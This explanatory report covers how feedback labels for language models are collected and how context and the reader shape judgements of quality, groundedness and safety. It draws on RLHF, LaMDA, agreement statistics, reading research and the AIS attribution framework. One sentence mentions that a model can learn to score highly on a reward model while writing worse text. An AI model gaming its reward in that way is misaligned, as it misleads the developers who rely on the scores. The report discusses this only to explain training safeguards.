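# Collecting and using feedback on text quality, groundedness and safety when the judgement depends on context and reader

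## What feedback labels are and what they are assumed to measure

Feedback learning changes a language model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its outputs. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The text it first learns from, much of it from the internet, does not show which of two adequate answers a person would prefer. People supply that information by reading outputs and judging which one is better or whether an output has some property. Developers then turn these judgements into a training signal. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

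RLHF is now one of several methods for training a language model after its first pass over internet text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition September 2026) places it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the form of question and answer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. That leaves human feedback to cover style, tone and other preferences that are hard to quantify, so the labels matter most where there is no reference answer.

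### From two answers to a trained model

Lambert gives two answers to the example prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." The blunt one tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one quick run-through and choosing one or two points to get across, and then tells the user it's fine to rest.

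Before anyone can compare such answers, developers need a model that answers at all. Fresh from its first training, a model only continues text. Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it named George W. Bush and then ran on into gambling law and calendar facts. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Then they sample two or more answers to each of many prompts and show them to raters, the people who judge the texts. Suppose a rater picks the warm answer. The record of that choice is a preference label. (The term also covers a score that a rater gives to a single output.)

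Developers then train a reward model. They usually take a copy of the language model, change its last layer so that it outputs one number instead of a next word, and train it to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. Most developers add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what people want and a model can learn to score well while writing worse.

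Raters need not see that last step. A few choices about stage fright can set the tone of replies to everyone who later writes in distress, through the reward model's estimate of why raters made those choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists expert raters, AI feedback and automatic task verifiers as alternatives to ordinary raters as sources of labels. A language model that does the rating is called a model judge.

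### What a score difference means

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. In its older form each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If 75 of 100 raters prefer the warm answer, A, to the blunt one, B, the odds for A are three to one. Then exp(rA − rB) = 3, so the score difference, rA − rB, is ln 3, about 1.10. An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 90:10 split gives ln 9, about 2.20.

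Training finds this gap by repeatedly adjusting the reward model to lower its average loss. The loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1.10, the loss is about 0.29 for each of the 75 majority labels and about 1.39 for each of the 25 minority labels, which averages 0.56. Any other gap gives a higher average. If the reward model scored the two answers equally, for example, the loss would be 0.69 on every label.

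The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves them unchanged. A high score does not show that an answer is good, and both answers in a pair may be bad. The gap of 1.10 also does not show how the split arose. It could come from a hundred raters who each lean slightly towards the warm answer, or from 75 who are sure of the warm answer and 25 who are just as sure of the blunt one. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the formula as a local approximation, useful because it yields a simple loss, and describes the reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

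### Quality, groundedness and safety

A rater who picks the warm answer may have liked its kindness, its practical advice or simply its length, and the label does not record which. An alternative is to ask raters to judge one property of the text, called an attribute, at a time. Google did this for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. The system is no longer current, but its definitions are unusually explicit. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) gives them as follows.

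| Attribute | Definition | Rule for a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | The response makes sense in context and contradicts nothing said earlier | 3 of 5 raters say yes |
| Specificity | The response fits this context and not many others | 3 of 5 say yes; a rater who denied sensibleness counts as a no |
| Interestingness | The response is likely to catch attention or arouse curiosity, or is unexpected, witty or insightful | 3 of 5 say yes; a rater who denied specificity counts as a no |
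| Safety | The response breaks none of a written list of safety rules | For every rule, 2 of 3 raters see no violation |
| Groundedness | Of the responses that make claims about the external world, the share whose claims authoritative external sources can support | Majority of 3 raters, response by response |

Quality is the simple average of sensibleness, specificity and interestingness. The last two were added because the measures before them were too easy to satisfy. A bot that replies "I don't know" to questions and "Ok" to anything else still scores 70% for sensibleness. Such generic replies score poorly on specificity. For example, "Me too" in reply to "I love Eurovision" scores zero because it would fit many other conversations. Interestingness is needed because a reply can be sensible and specific but still useless, such as one that explains throwing a ball as picking it up and then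 throwing it.

Groundedness is calculated only over responses that make claims about the world. If 40 of 100 responses make such claims and 30 of those have support, groundedness is 75%. Thoppilan and colleagues also report informativeness, which divides the supported responses by all responses and here would be 30%. If a model makes claims in fewer of its responses, informativeness can fall while groundedness stays the same.

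The safety rules cover three groups of problems: risks of harm, unjust impacts on people with sensitive characteristics, and misinformation, a group in which Google also included opinions likely to incite strong disagreement. Google derived the rules from its own AI Principles and wrote them for American society, a limit that Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge. Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, point out that the moral constraints on the chatbot come entirely from these rules, since it could be grounded, specific, sensible and helpful while using slurs. They also ask for whom a system is safe, since a hammer is safe for most adults but dangerous for a small child.

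Each vote in the table produces a gold label, a single rating that everyone who uses the data treats as correct. The label doesn't show whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0. Google trained LaMDA to predict these labels for its own candidate responses, rather than to learn from pairs of answers. Candidates that fell below a safety threshold were dropped and the rest were ranked, with sensibleness weighted three times as heavily as specificity or interestingness because that worked well in practice. Rating the attributes separately makes the trade-off between them visible, but someone still has to choose the weights.

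Developers now put more of their criteria in writing. Lambert's textbook has sections on rubrics, which are lists of criteria, written for a particular prompt, that a model judge can check, and on model specifications, which are documents describing the behaviour a developer wants. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) breaks its subject into narrow metrics that a conversation passes or fails, and its developers had outside experts review 18 of them, including whether each was relevant. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend a process from the social sciences in which developers first narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition, then tie the definition to things an observer can see, and only then write instructions for raters or build a classifier. For text that demeans social groups, this means naming the groups, listing patterns such as equating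 a group with an animal, and counting how often those patterns occur. People who are not engineers can then argue about the definition while it can still be changed.

### How much depends on context and reader

Even a full definition leaves room for judgement. With this in mind, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) surveyed the field in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*. They searched the titles of papers published up to February 2023 in the ACL Anthology, a library of language-processing research, and on the preprint server arXiv. After reading abstracts and introductions, they kept 57 of 175 candidates, then added 38 papers from the reference lists. Of these 95 papers, 72 described training models to produce text that people prefer or value, 50 of them with large language models. The researchers recorded how each paper defined preferences or values, whether it took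 them to be universal, who gave the feedback and how it was used in training.

Kirk and colleagues believe that "most text attributes retain some degree of contextual subjectivity". This belief motivates their survey, which does not measure subjectivity attribute by attribute. The survey does collect some signs that they are right, including several projects that wrote detailed guidelines and still found low agreement between raters, but haste or muddled instructions could also explain low agreement. Kirk and colleagues also concede that the line between objective and subjective is hard to maintain. For example, whether a text cites a reference for its claims is nearly a matter of fact, but whether the reference makes a reader trust the text more varies from person to person.

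Contextual subjectivity has two parts that call for different remedies. Context dependence is variation in a judgement that disappears once someone states the purpose, audience and situation of the text. Raters may disagree over the two answers about the presentation because some imagine a nervous student and others an experienced manager who wants a quick plan. Telling them which one it is may resolve the disagreement. Reader dependence is the variation that remains between careful readers who have the same context. Some people will still find the warm answer cloying even when they know everything about the nervous student.

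In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the standard feedback pipeline: the rater has a preference about the output, the rating task captures that preference, and aggregating the ratings recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They argue that these assumptions hold only if raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have views that last across time and context, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad output plausibly meet these conditions, but questions about harm, political neutrality or emotional support are less likely to.

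Other researchers had already disputed the third assumption, arguing that disagreement can reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, using tests on two feedback datasets. Their argument adds another possible explanation for the 75:25 split. If one rater chooses the warm answer in 75% of contexts, a developer can defend treating that as a weak preference and training on it. But the same frequency can come from a rater who has no view, or from one who tends to pick whichever answer appears first, and the Bradley–Terry formula assigns 1.10 in all three cases.

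### Reliability, validity and agreement beyond chance

Two ideas from measurement theory, reliability and validity, separate these problems. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when the same rater repeats it a week later or another rater repeats it. Validity is how well it measures what its makers say it measures. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid. Raters who always pick the longer answer agree perfectly, but their labels measure length instead of quality.

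Percentage agreement is the simplest check on reliability, but it overstates how reliable the labels are, because two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. For example, two raters might each call 70 of 100 texts good and give the same label to 70 of them. Two raters who guessed independently, each calling 70% of texts good, would give the same label to about 58.

| | Second rater: good | Second rater: not good |
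|---|---|---|
| **First rater: good** | 55 | 15 |
| **First rater: not good** | 15 | 15 |

If they had handed out their verdicts at random, at these same rates, both would say "good" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both "not good" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Expected agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

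kappa = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

So 70% agreement is a little over a quarter of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. This figure, called kappa, also depends on how common the attribute is. At 70% agreement, kappa is 0.40 if two raters each call half the texts good, but 0.06 if they each call 80% good. This matters for safety labels, where most ordinary outputs pass, and it makes kappas for different attributes hard to compare.

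Published agreement percentages often need to be corrected for chance before they mean much. Kirk and colleagues report that two of them agreed on 82% of 70 articles when deciding which to include in the survey. If each accepted about a third, the share of candidates finally included, kappa would be near 0.59.

No agreement statistic tests validity, and LaMDA shows how raters could agree on labels that do not measure the intended concept. Thoppilan and colleagues define groundedness as support in known sources and state that such support does not guarantee accuracy. Yet their written instructions asked raters to use a search tool to check whether the response was factually correct. The instructions for sensibleness also told raters to mark down anything factually wrong, although its definition covers only context and contradiction. All five raters could follow the sensibleness instructions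 exactly and reach a kappa of 1, but their labels would measure a mixture of sense and truth. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) also asks whether an evaluation covers the whole of its concept or only the part that is easy to measure. A safety list that omits a kind of harm does not cover the whole concept, however well its raters agree.

The expert review of ImpactBench checked the model judge's verdicts separately from the metrics themselves. The judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. The experts gave the metrics a mean relevance of 3.42 out of 4, but recommended changing a metric's label in ten of their 33 assessments. Wallach and colleagues add that abstract concepts have no agreed set of true scores to compare with, so evidence of validity has to come from several sources and be gathered again for each new use. Labels that capture helpfulness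 well for anxious students may not do so for managers who want a quick plan.

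## Why quality and coherence depend on context and reader

A short explanation of antibiotics for an eight-year-old might read, "Antibiotics kill bacteria. They won't help with a cold. Keep taking them for as long as the doctor told you, even if you feel better." A nurse who finds it on a desk may call it thin because it names no drug or dose. If she then learns that a parent will read it aloud to a sick child, she will probably think better of it. The words haven't changed, so her first judgement was based partly on a guess about what the text was for.

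What counts as a fault in a text depends on its purpose. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) surveyed twenty years of criticism of how researchers evaluate generated text. They separate intrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people doing a task. For the antibiotics text, a preference label is intrinsic, while asking the child what he should do on the day he feels better is extrinsic. The two kinds of evaluation can give different results. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Belz and Gatt, who concluded that a system's skill at producing human-like text may have nothing to do with how well people perform their task. But extrinsic tests are harder to standardise, and in a 2015 count, about 75% of published systems relied on intrinsic ones.

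### How readers supply missing links

The antibiotics text jumps from bacteria to colds with no sentence connecting them. The nurse may not notice the jump because she knows that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics don't act on viruses, but the child has to guess how the two are related.

Reading researchers distinguish cohesion, the degree to which a text makes the relations between its ideas explicit, from coherence, which readers build. Kintsch and Rawson explain that words on the page often signal how ideas relate, but when they don't, readers must infer the connection. The understanding readers build has two layers. The textbase is the network of ideas that the text states, and the situation model joins those ideas to what the reader already knows. A child with only a textbase can repeat that antibiotics won't help with a cold, but he needs a situation model to work out whether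 they would help with flu.

Long, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition*, wrote a more and a less coherent version of plot summaries of *Star Trek* episodes. The less coherent versions called one character "Geordi", "LaForge" and "the chief engineer" in turn, without saying that these were the same man. A fan knows this, but a newcomer may think they are three people. In two experiments, the effect of coherence on how vividly students recollected sentences from the stories depended on how much they knew about *Star Trek*. The second experiment measured recollection separately from a mere sense of familiarity, and familiarity showed no such dependence.

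### When a less cohesive text served readers better

If readers build coherence themselves, a text with gaps might help those who can fill them. McNamara and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better*, tested this in two experiments. In the first, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, then recalled it freely, answered written questions and sorted key words. They did better when the text was globally coherent (its ideas fitted under an overall theme) and when it explained more.

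The second experiment also varied local coherence, the ease of connecting one sentence to the next. Crossing the two kinds of coherence gave four versions of the text, from coherent at both levels to coherent at neither. Readers who knew little about the subject benefited from a coherent text, but readers who knew a lot benefited from the minimally coherent one. McNamara and colleagues argue that knowledgeable readers benefited because they had to work out the unstated relations for themselves. The gain showed up mainly on inference questions, problem solving and the sorting task, which draw on the situation model. Free recall and questions about what the text stated mostly measured a shallower understanding.

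Later results make the second finding look fragile. Long and colleagues list three patterns from McNamara's early experiments on deep understanding. In some comparisons coherence had no effect, in others only knowledgeable readers did better with the less coherent text, and in others coherence had opposite effects on knowledgeable and less knowledgeable readers. *Effect of Text Cohesion on Comprehension of Biology Texts* (Ozuru, Dempsey and colleagues, 2005) describes a 2001 study by McNamara in which more cohesion hurt knowledgeable readers only on questions about what the text stated, which had shown little effect in 1996.

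Ozuru and colleagues gave 108 psychology students two biology texts on unfamiliar topics, one in a more cohesive version and the other in a less cohesive one. In the preprint *Revisiting the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2020), McCarthy, Steinberg and colleagues, including McNamara, gave 511 high school students a longer test on either ecosystems or women's suffrage. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

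| Readers and measure | Less cohesive text | More cohesive text |
|---|---|---|
| Ozuru and colleagues: less topic knowledge, stated facts | 18 | 25 |
| Ozuru and colleagues: more topic knowledge, stated facts | 38 | 40 |
| Ozuru and colleagues: less topic knowledge, links between nearby sentences | 13 | 12 |
| Ozuru and colleagues: more topic knowledge, links between nearby sentences | 37 | 34 |
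| McCarthy and colleagues: ecosystems, whole test | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| McCarthy and colleagues: women's suffrage, whole test | 34.4 | 33.9 |

In the first study, cohesion clearly helped only the students who knew least, and only on questions about stated facts. Even the better-informed half knew little about the topics, so Ozuru and colleagues did not test expert readers such as nurses. Their cohesive versions were also more than 50% longer (one text grew from 604 words to 968), because adding links meant adding definitions and background. Any benefit could therefore come from the extra information rather than from cohesion.

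McCarthy and colleagues found no sign that the effect of cohesion depended on prior knowledge (p = 0.87 for ecosystems and 0.33 for women's suffrage), and they report failing to replicate the earlier findings. Cohesion did have a small positive effect for women's suffrage once the analysis accounted for reading skill and knowledge. They suggest that their edits may have missed the passages that mattered for the questions, or that the guidance built into the test made up for the gaps. In both studies, students who knew more scored higher. There is strong evidence that prior knowledge shapes what a reader gets from a text, but the evidence that gaps help experts is too mixed to justify cutting the connecting words from a leaflet for nurses.

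All of these experiments measured what readers understood or remembered. A preference label records which version a reader prefers, and none of the results above show that. If the 1996 result holds for some readers, a knowledgeable rater could sincerely choose the smoother text and learn less from it.

### Judging a sentence and judging a document

Raters can only use the text they are shown. This became an issue in machine translation after *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) defined parity with human translators. Under that definition, a machine reaches parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the quality scores for a set of its translations and those for the human versions. Whether it reaches parity therefore depends partly on how the test is designed, including how much text the raters see.

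In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the claim of parity by asking raters to compare human and machine translations for adequacy (whether the meaning survives) and fluency (whether the text reads naturally). Raters saw either isolated sentences or entire documents, and they preferred the human translation more strongly when they saw documents. Some errors are hard or impossible to spot in a single sentence. For example, if a translation calls the same official "the minister" in one sentence and "the secretary" in the next, each sentence seems fine by itself, but a reader of the whole article will wonder who the second person is.

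Läubli and colleagues based their argument on translation systems from 2018 that are long out of date, but it applies more strongly to better systems. As translation improves, errors within sentences become rarer, and the choice of the better version depends on errors that are visible only across a document. Raters who see isolated sentences may then agree closely because they all miss the same errors. Other researchers later re-examined claims of parity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large-scale study of how people evaluate translations, cites two such reassessments, one of them about claims of superhuman performance in 2019. It also cites research on "translationese", the traces that translating leaves in a text, and their effect on test sets.

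### How readers weigh the parts of quality

Two readers can know the same things and rate every quality of two texts identically, but still prefer different texts because they weight those qualities differently. Suppose both give story A 0.9 for readability and 0.3 for thematic variety, and give story B 0.4 and 0.8. The first reader puts 70% of the weight on readability and 30% on variety, so A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72 and B scores 0.52. The second reader reverses the weights and gets 0.48 for A and 0.68 for B.

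Weights matter because a text that is good in one respect may be poor in another. Gehrmann and colleagues report a reanalysis of summaries from a 2004 evaluation that found almost no correlation between language quality and coverage, the share of the source's meaning that a summary conveyed. A summary did, however, need decent language to reach high coverage. Any single score for such a summary depends on somebody's decision about which quality matters more, as it did in LaMDA, where sensibleness had triple weight.

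Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, used this idea to explain why studies of AI fiction contradict each other. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For four of the datasets they report how often readers favoured the AI texts:

| Readers | Human writers | AI systems | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 57.59% |
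| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 22.95% |
| 6 literary experts | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.12% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.16% |

The differences in the last column can't be attributed to expertise alone, because the writing that AI text was compared with also varied between groups of readers. The experts compared AI text with work by accomplished professionals, and the business students did not. The AI systems also date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how critics would judge a current model.

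Marco and colleagues therefore looked at what each reader seemed to value. They measured 17 features of every story, such as sentence length, variety of themes and swings in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict which of two stories that reader had scored higher. They sorted the readers into two groups by how heavily each reader's classifier relied on each feature. Most lay readers were in a group whose choices depended on readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. Most experts were in the other group, for whom thematic variety, sentence rhythm and sentiment counted for more. The literature students were spread across both. The match with expertise is more impressive because the sorting used no information about the readers' backgrounds.

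This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the readers, because each group judged its own stories with its own rating form, and a classifier can only pick up features that vary among the stories it was trained on. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational and that an experiment would have to change specific features while holding others constant. A better test would give critics and business students the same stories. The weights people give to features may also depend partly on the setting in which they judge. *PrefPalette* (2025) models preferences as weights on 19 attributes, covering social norms and cultural values, and uses them to compare social contexts. Its developers did not directly check the learned attributes against human annotations.

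This evidence does not show which attributes people disagree about most. Marco and colleagues added up each reader's scores on the separate dimensions before modelling them, so their results cannot show whether readers disagree more about originality than about coherence. To find out, a developer would need to keep the scores separate and have the same raters judge every attribute on the same texts.

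### What readers compare a text with

Scores on a scale hide the comparison that a reader has in mind. An editor who works with published novelists may give a competent story 3 out of 7, and a teacher who has spent the week marking homework may give it 6. To put readers on a common footing, Marco and colleagues rescaled each person's scores between that person's own lowest and highest:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

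If each reader's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a 5 from a reader whose scores ran from 3 to 6 becomes (5 − 3) / (6 − 3), or about 0.67. A 5 from a reader who never scored below 5 becomes 0. This removes differences in how severely readers score, but it also removes real differences in the quality of what they read. If the second reader happened to get a better batch of stories, rescaling gives a decent text the lowest possible score.

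Stating the comparison openly helps only if the comparison is a good one. Many automatic measures score a translation by its similarity to a human-written reference. Gehrmann and colleagues cite evidence that several common measures may fail to reward good translations when the reference itself contains translationese. A more natural translation can then lose points for differing from an awkward reference.

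### Where careful readers mostly agree

One could reasonably object that some faults seem to have nothing to do with the reader's taste or background. A leaflet that says the tablets last seven days and then tells the patient to take the final one on day ten is wrong for both the child and the nurse, and so is a sentence with a missing verb. On this view, researchers have exaggerated how subjective quality is by grouping such faults with charm and originality.

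In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) draw a distinction that supports part of the objection. They studied topic models, which summarise large collections of documents as lists of words that tend to occur together. They treat coherence as a quality of the words, and interpretability as whether a given reader can imagine a situation that connects them. One of their example lists contains "logic", "quantum", "formal" and "automata", and what it seems to be about depends on whether the reader has met formal semantics or quantum physics. The distinction carries over in part to prose, though prose is very different from a word list. The antibiotics text leaves out the link between bacteria and colds whoever reads it, but whether the omission spoils the explanation depends on the reader.

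The objection holds best for plain errors that anyone can see in the passage, and less well for errors that take knowledge to find. If a text warns against giving penicillins to a patient with an allergy and then recommends amoxicillin, it contradicts itself whoever reads it, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. A nurse will see the contradiction, but most parents asked to label the text would miss it. Judging grammar also takes some context, because a missing verb is normal in a headline and dialect is normal in a character's speech, though stating the genre should settle most such cases.

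Readers may also agree that a fault exists and disagree about how much it matters. One rater rejects an otherwise excellent answer for a misplaced comma that another barely notices. A higher score on a measurable quality doesn't always mean better text, either. In Marco and colleagues' data, the human stories that experts preferred scored lower on similarity between neighbouring sentences, a common automatic stand-in for local coherence. Marco and colleagues suggest that experts may enjoy less predictable transitions, which fits the idea that knowledgeable readers like to fill gaps but doesn't test it.

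### Separating context dependence from reader dependence

Researchers can find out whether a disagreement comes from the context or the reader by stating the context, asking again and seeing how much disagreement remains. Experiments that add missing context to people's queries use the same logic.

Suppose 20 nurses read the antibiotics text and answer the question "Is this a good explanation?" Ten say yes and ten say no, so 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 possible pairs of nurses disagree, or 53%. The researcher then adds that a parent will read the text aloud to an eight-year-old who starts antibiotics tonight, and asks whether it is a good explanation for that child. Now 17 say yes and three say no, so 17 × 3 = 51 pairs disagree, or 27%. In this invented case, roughly half of the disagreement came from different guesses about the context.

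Some people change their answers when asked the same question again, so a second group should answer it twice without the added context. If disagreement in that group also fell from 53% to 27%, the added context would not explain the drop in the first group.

Not all of the remaining 27% is reader dependence. One of the three nurses may have misread the question. Another may be imagining a child who has taken antibiotics many times before, in which case the context needs a sentence about his history. Asking the nurses for their reasons helps to distinguish these cases. If the third nurse has understood everything and still believes that an eight-year-old should learn the word "virus", while her colleagues think it would only confuse him, that is reader dependence, and more detail about the child may not resolve it. A dispute over the amoxicillin text could also continue after the context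 is fully stated, even though one side is right, so lasting disagreement does not prove that every answer is equally good.

Stating the context can also increase disagreement. All 20 nurses might reject the text at first because they assume it is a leaflet for adults, then disagree once they hear about the child. Because agreement can come from a shared assumption like this, close agreement on a question asked without context is weak evidence that an attribute is objective.

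The context has to specify whose needs count. "Written for a child and read by a nurse" could mean that the nurse is checking the text on the child's behalf, or that she wants to learn something from it herself. She can reasonably approve it in the first case and reject it in the second. Even when she knows she is judging for the child, she can't set aside what she knows about viruses. All 20 nurses could agree that the child will follow the text and all be wrong, because each supplied the missing link without noticing. To find out, someone has to read the text to some eight-year-olds and ask them whether antibiotics would help with flu, and why.

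## Why groundedness and safety depend on context and reader

A rater who checks whether a source supports a sentence has to decide what counts as a source and how much a reader may add to it. Two careful raters who decide differently can label the same sentence differently, even though the task looks simpler than judging whether an eight-year-old will follow an explanation.

### Support and truth

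A sentence can be true but unsupported by the source given for it. In an example from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), someone asks which musical the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from. The reply correctly calls it a show tune from the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical *Carousel*. The passage offered as its source, which is about Liverpool Football Club, names the musical and its writers but not the year. Conversely, if a web page misprints the year as 1954, a reply that repeats 1954 is supported but false.

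Rashkin and colleagues at Google developed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) to judge only whether a source supports a statement. A system's sentence, s, is attributable to the passage it cites, P, if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm the statement "According to P, s". Whether P is reliable has to be measured separately.

Before applying this test, a rater has to know what the sentence means in its conversation. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked alone. After a question about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the rater tests this fuller version, which linguists call an explicature. A passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports it, although the reader has to subtract one from the other. Support can also depend on when someone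 wrote the sentence. A passage that gives Harrison's death as 29 November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" if someone wrote it in 2021, but not in 2010.

The framework therefore fixes some of the context by definition, but not the reader, because an actual rater has to stand in for the generic hearer. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's cultural background and expertise can affect the judgement.

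### What the rater has to decide

Whether a reply is grounded depends partly on which sources count. For LaMDA's groundedness score, raters can use any authoritative source they can find, while for AIS they can use only the source the system supplies. The *Carousel* reply passes the LaMDA test because a quick search confirms the year, but it fails the AIS test.

The reply fails completely under AIS, because one unsupported detail makes the whole output unsupported. A rater who scored each claim separately could give it two out of three, for the musical and its writers. Rashkin and colleagues chose a single yes-or-no question partly because it is simpler for raters. They also wanted raters to judge a summary as a whole, because two supported sentences can still mislead together, for example by putting events in the wrong order.

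Raters also need to know which claims they can take as known. When Google collected groundedness data for LaMDA, Thoppilan and colleagues assumed that a claim was common knowledge, and needed no checking, if three raters all knew it to be true. The rule is workable, but its results depend on which three people do the rating, since football fans would accept some claims about football that other raters would have to look up.

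### One sentence with two defensible labels

Rashkin and colleagues give a made-up example that combines these decisions. The source lists running times of 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The sentence to check gives the full running time of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes.

A lenient reader adds 178, 179 and 201, gets 558 and labels the sentence as supported. A strict reader gets the same total but labels the sentence as unsupported, because the source never mentions a trilogy and a reader would have to know already that these three films make it up. The source also uses the word "theatrical" only for the first film, so the other two figures might describe longer editions, and the total would then mix two kinds of running time.

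The AIS instructions favour the strict reader, because they tell raters to add no assumptions beyond what the text conveys. But working out Harrison's age also takes arithmetic and a little common sense, which the framework accepts. The dispute is about the trilogy and the editions. A rule that raters may rely on facts printed on the film posters would settle the first, and a rule that an edition named once applies to the whole list would settle the second. With both rules, the two readers should agree on this sentence. Under a broader rule, such as "assume what any educated person knows", they would instead disagree about what educated people know about films.

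### How often trained raters agreed on support

Rashkin and colleagues tested AIS on four kinds of text, with nine full-time raters in Hyderabad and five judgements per item. The raters first saw the output without its source and decided whether its meaning was clear. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported the output. The order mattered because readers tend to forgive a vague sentence once they know from the source what it must mean.

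The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for any number of raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Type of text | Pairs of raters who agreed on support | Alpha for support | Alpha for clear meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 89% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Answers in a conversation | 89% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
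| Chat replies based on Wikipedia | 88% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Descriptions of tables | 92% | 0.74 | 0.84 |

These figures for support are good, but the raters trained together. They wrote out their reasons in a pilot, received corrections and passed difficult cases back to the researchers, who expanded the guidelines. A team trained this way can learn a shared convention that outsiders don't follow. Two of the researchers also labelled 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers. Alpha between the raters and these experts was 0.61 for support in the summaries and 0.54 in the answers. On whether a summary's meaning was clear, alpha was −0.04, which is no agreement beyond chance.

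When the experts and raters disagreed, the experts were usually stricter, and most of the disagreements involved vague wording. In the conversational answers, many were about names. Raters also disagreed with each other about names. For example, a reply about an award to a woman named Ann Veneman cited a passage that called her only "she" and "Veneman", and three of the five raters labelled the reply as unsupported. Someone who knows of her may not notice this, while someone who doesn't may wonder whether it is the same woman. Rashkin and colleagues concluded that instructions should tell raters whether a surname is enough. This is a minor case of context dependence, and a written rule can remove most of it.

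Other cases depend more on the reader. One news summary reported that a Swedish football club's 42-year-old kit man had kept a clean sheet while the regular goalkeepers were injured. The raters found it unclear. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that this judgement could depend on how well a rater knows the sport, and the journalist probably wrote for people who follow it.

How much a low attribution score matters depends on the purpose of the text. In the Wikipedia chat data, only 15.6% of the human-written replies were attributable to the supplied passage, compared with 92.4% for the best system tested. The people who wrote those replies had been asked to be engaging as well as informative, and they often added their own experiences. Someone who mentions that her parents come from Kentucky, for example, has not made a mistake, even though the passage doesn't support the statement.

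All the systems in these tests date from 2021 or earlier, and some of their errors were crude. Raters could agree less on subtler errors, so the alphas in the table are a poor guide to how well they would agree on a current model's output.

### Three meanings of "unsafe"

Raters call a text unsafe for at least three reasons: it could harm someone, it offends someone, or it breaches a written policy. A polite note recommending amoxicillin to a patient who is allergic to penicillin could do serious harm without offending anyone. A crude joke between friends may offend someone who overhears it but harm no one. The antibiotics text for the eight-year-old is neither harmful nor offensive, but it breaches Google's rules for LaMDA if they are read literally, because they include advice about medical issues and drugs among the things to avoid.

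LaMDA's safety labels record safety in the policy sense, as defined by a set of rules, and different rules would have given different counts for the same utterances. Thoppilan and colleagues report labels for 48,348 chatbot utterances, of which 41,810 (86.5%) counted as safe. That figure never described ordinary use, because Google had asked some participants to raise sensitive topics and others to provoke the chatbot. It is now mainly of historical interest, since the system is obsolete. The remaining 6,538 utterances carried 5,570 labels for harm, 2,560 for bias and 1,260 for misinformation, a total of 9,390, so many utterances must have had more than one label.

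### Harm and the user's situation

Harm depends on what happens after someone reads the text. Recommending amoxicillin is ordinary for many patients but dangerous for one who is allergic to it. A rater who learns about the allergy will almost certainly change her judgement, and so will most of her colleagues.

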